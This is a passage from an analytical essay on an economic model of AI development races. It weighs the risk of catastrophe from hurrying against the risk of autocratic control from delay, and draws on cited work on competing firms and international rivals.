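Their planner acts for the whole world and faces no rivals or elections. In a comment quoted in a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that an earlier version by Aschenbrenner treats safety policy as a collective global decision about consumption and danger. Governments often take risks because they fear that another country will conquer them, and getting richer may not remove that fear.

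A permanent totalitarian state could count as a catastrophe under the paper's definition, which would put *v*A close to zero. But in the model, the likelihood of that outcome doesn't depend on who develops a technology, so the model can't show whether a democracy should hurry. The newsletter article *AI acceleration* uses the paper to suggest that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all, which goes further than the paper does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that they aren't arguing against regulating risky technologies, and that bad policy could reverse their results.

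### Where the small model could mislead

*h* and *m* probably depend on the pace of development, though the model treats them as independent of it. A race could weaken democracy by speeding up automation and encouraging secrecy. Suppose a crash programme lowered the chance of democratic control at arrival from 0.85 to 0.80. A five-year delay would then be worthwhile if it cut *m* from 20 to 19.4 percent, so almost all the political argument for haste would disappear.

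Competition can also change how speed relates to safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between the two. Above a certain market size, the companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each company more resources always brings AI sooner, but whether this makes AI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

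A delay in one country may also do little about risks from another. In one version of the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival keeps racing after the leader finishes. Slowing the leader then cuts the worldwide chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 90 percent. If the rival takes as much care as the leader, the risk falls to 51 percent. Even the smaller improvement raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1 to 10 percent, which far outweighs the political harm from waiting in the base case. But a 90 percent risk would remain, and most of it would come from the rival.

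Control is also a matter of degree, but the model leaves out any weakening of Congress or the courts that stops short of a change of regime. If those checks weakened enough over five years to lower the value of democratic control from 1 to 0.95, the break-even point would fall from 17.2 to 13.3 percent. If an opposition Congress strengthened the checks instead, waiting would become more attractive.

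*v*A is the value of autocratic control on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and democratic control is 1. Data can't determine it, because no autocracy has ever controlled decisive AI, and people disagree about how much freedom is worth compared with survival or prosperity. In the model, if five years of work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 15 percent, delay is better whenever *v*A is above about 0.19.
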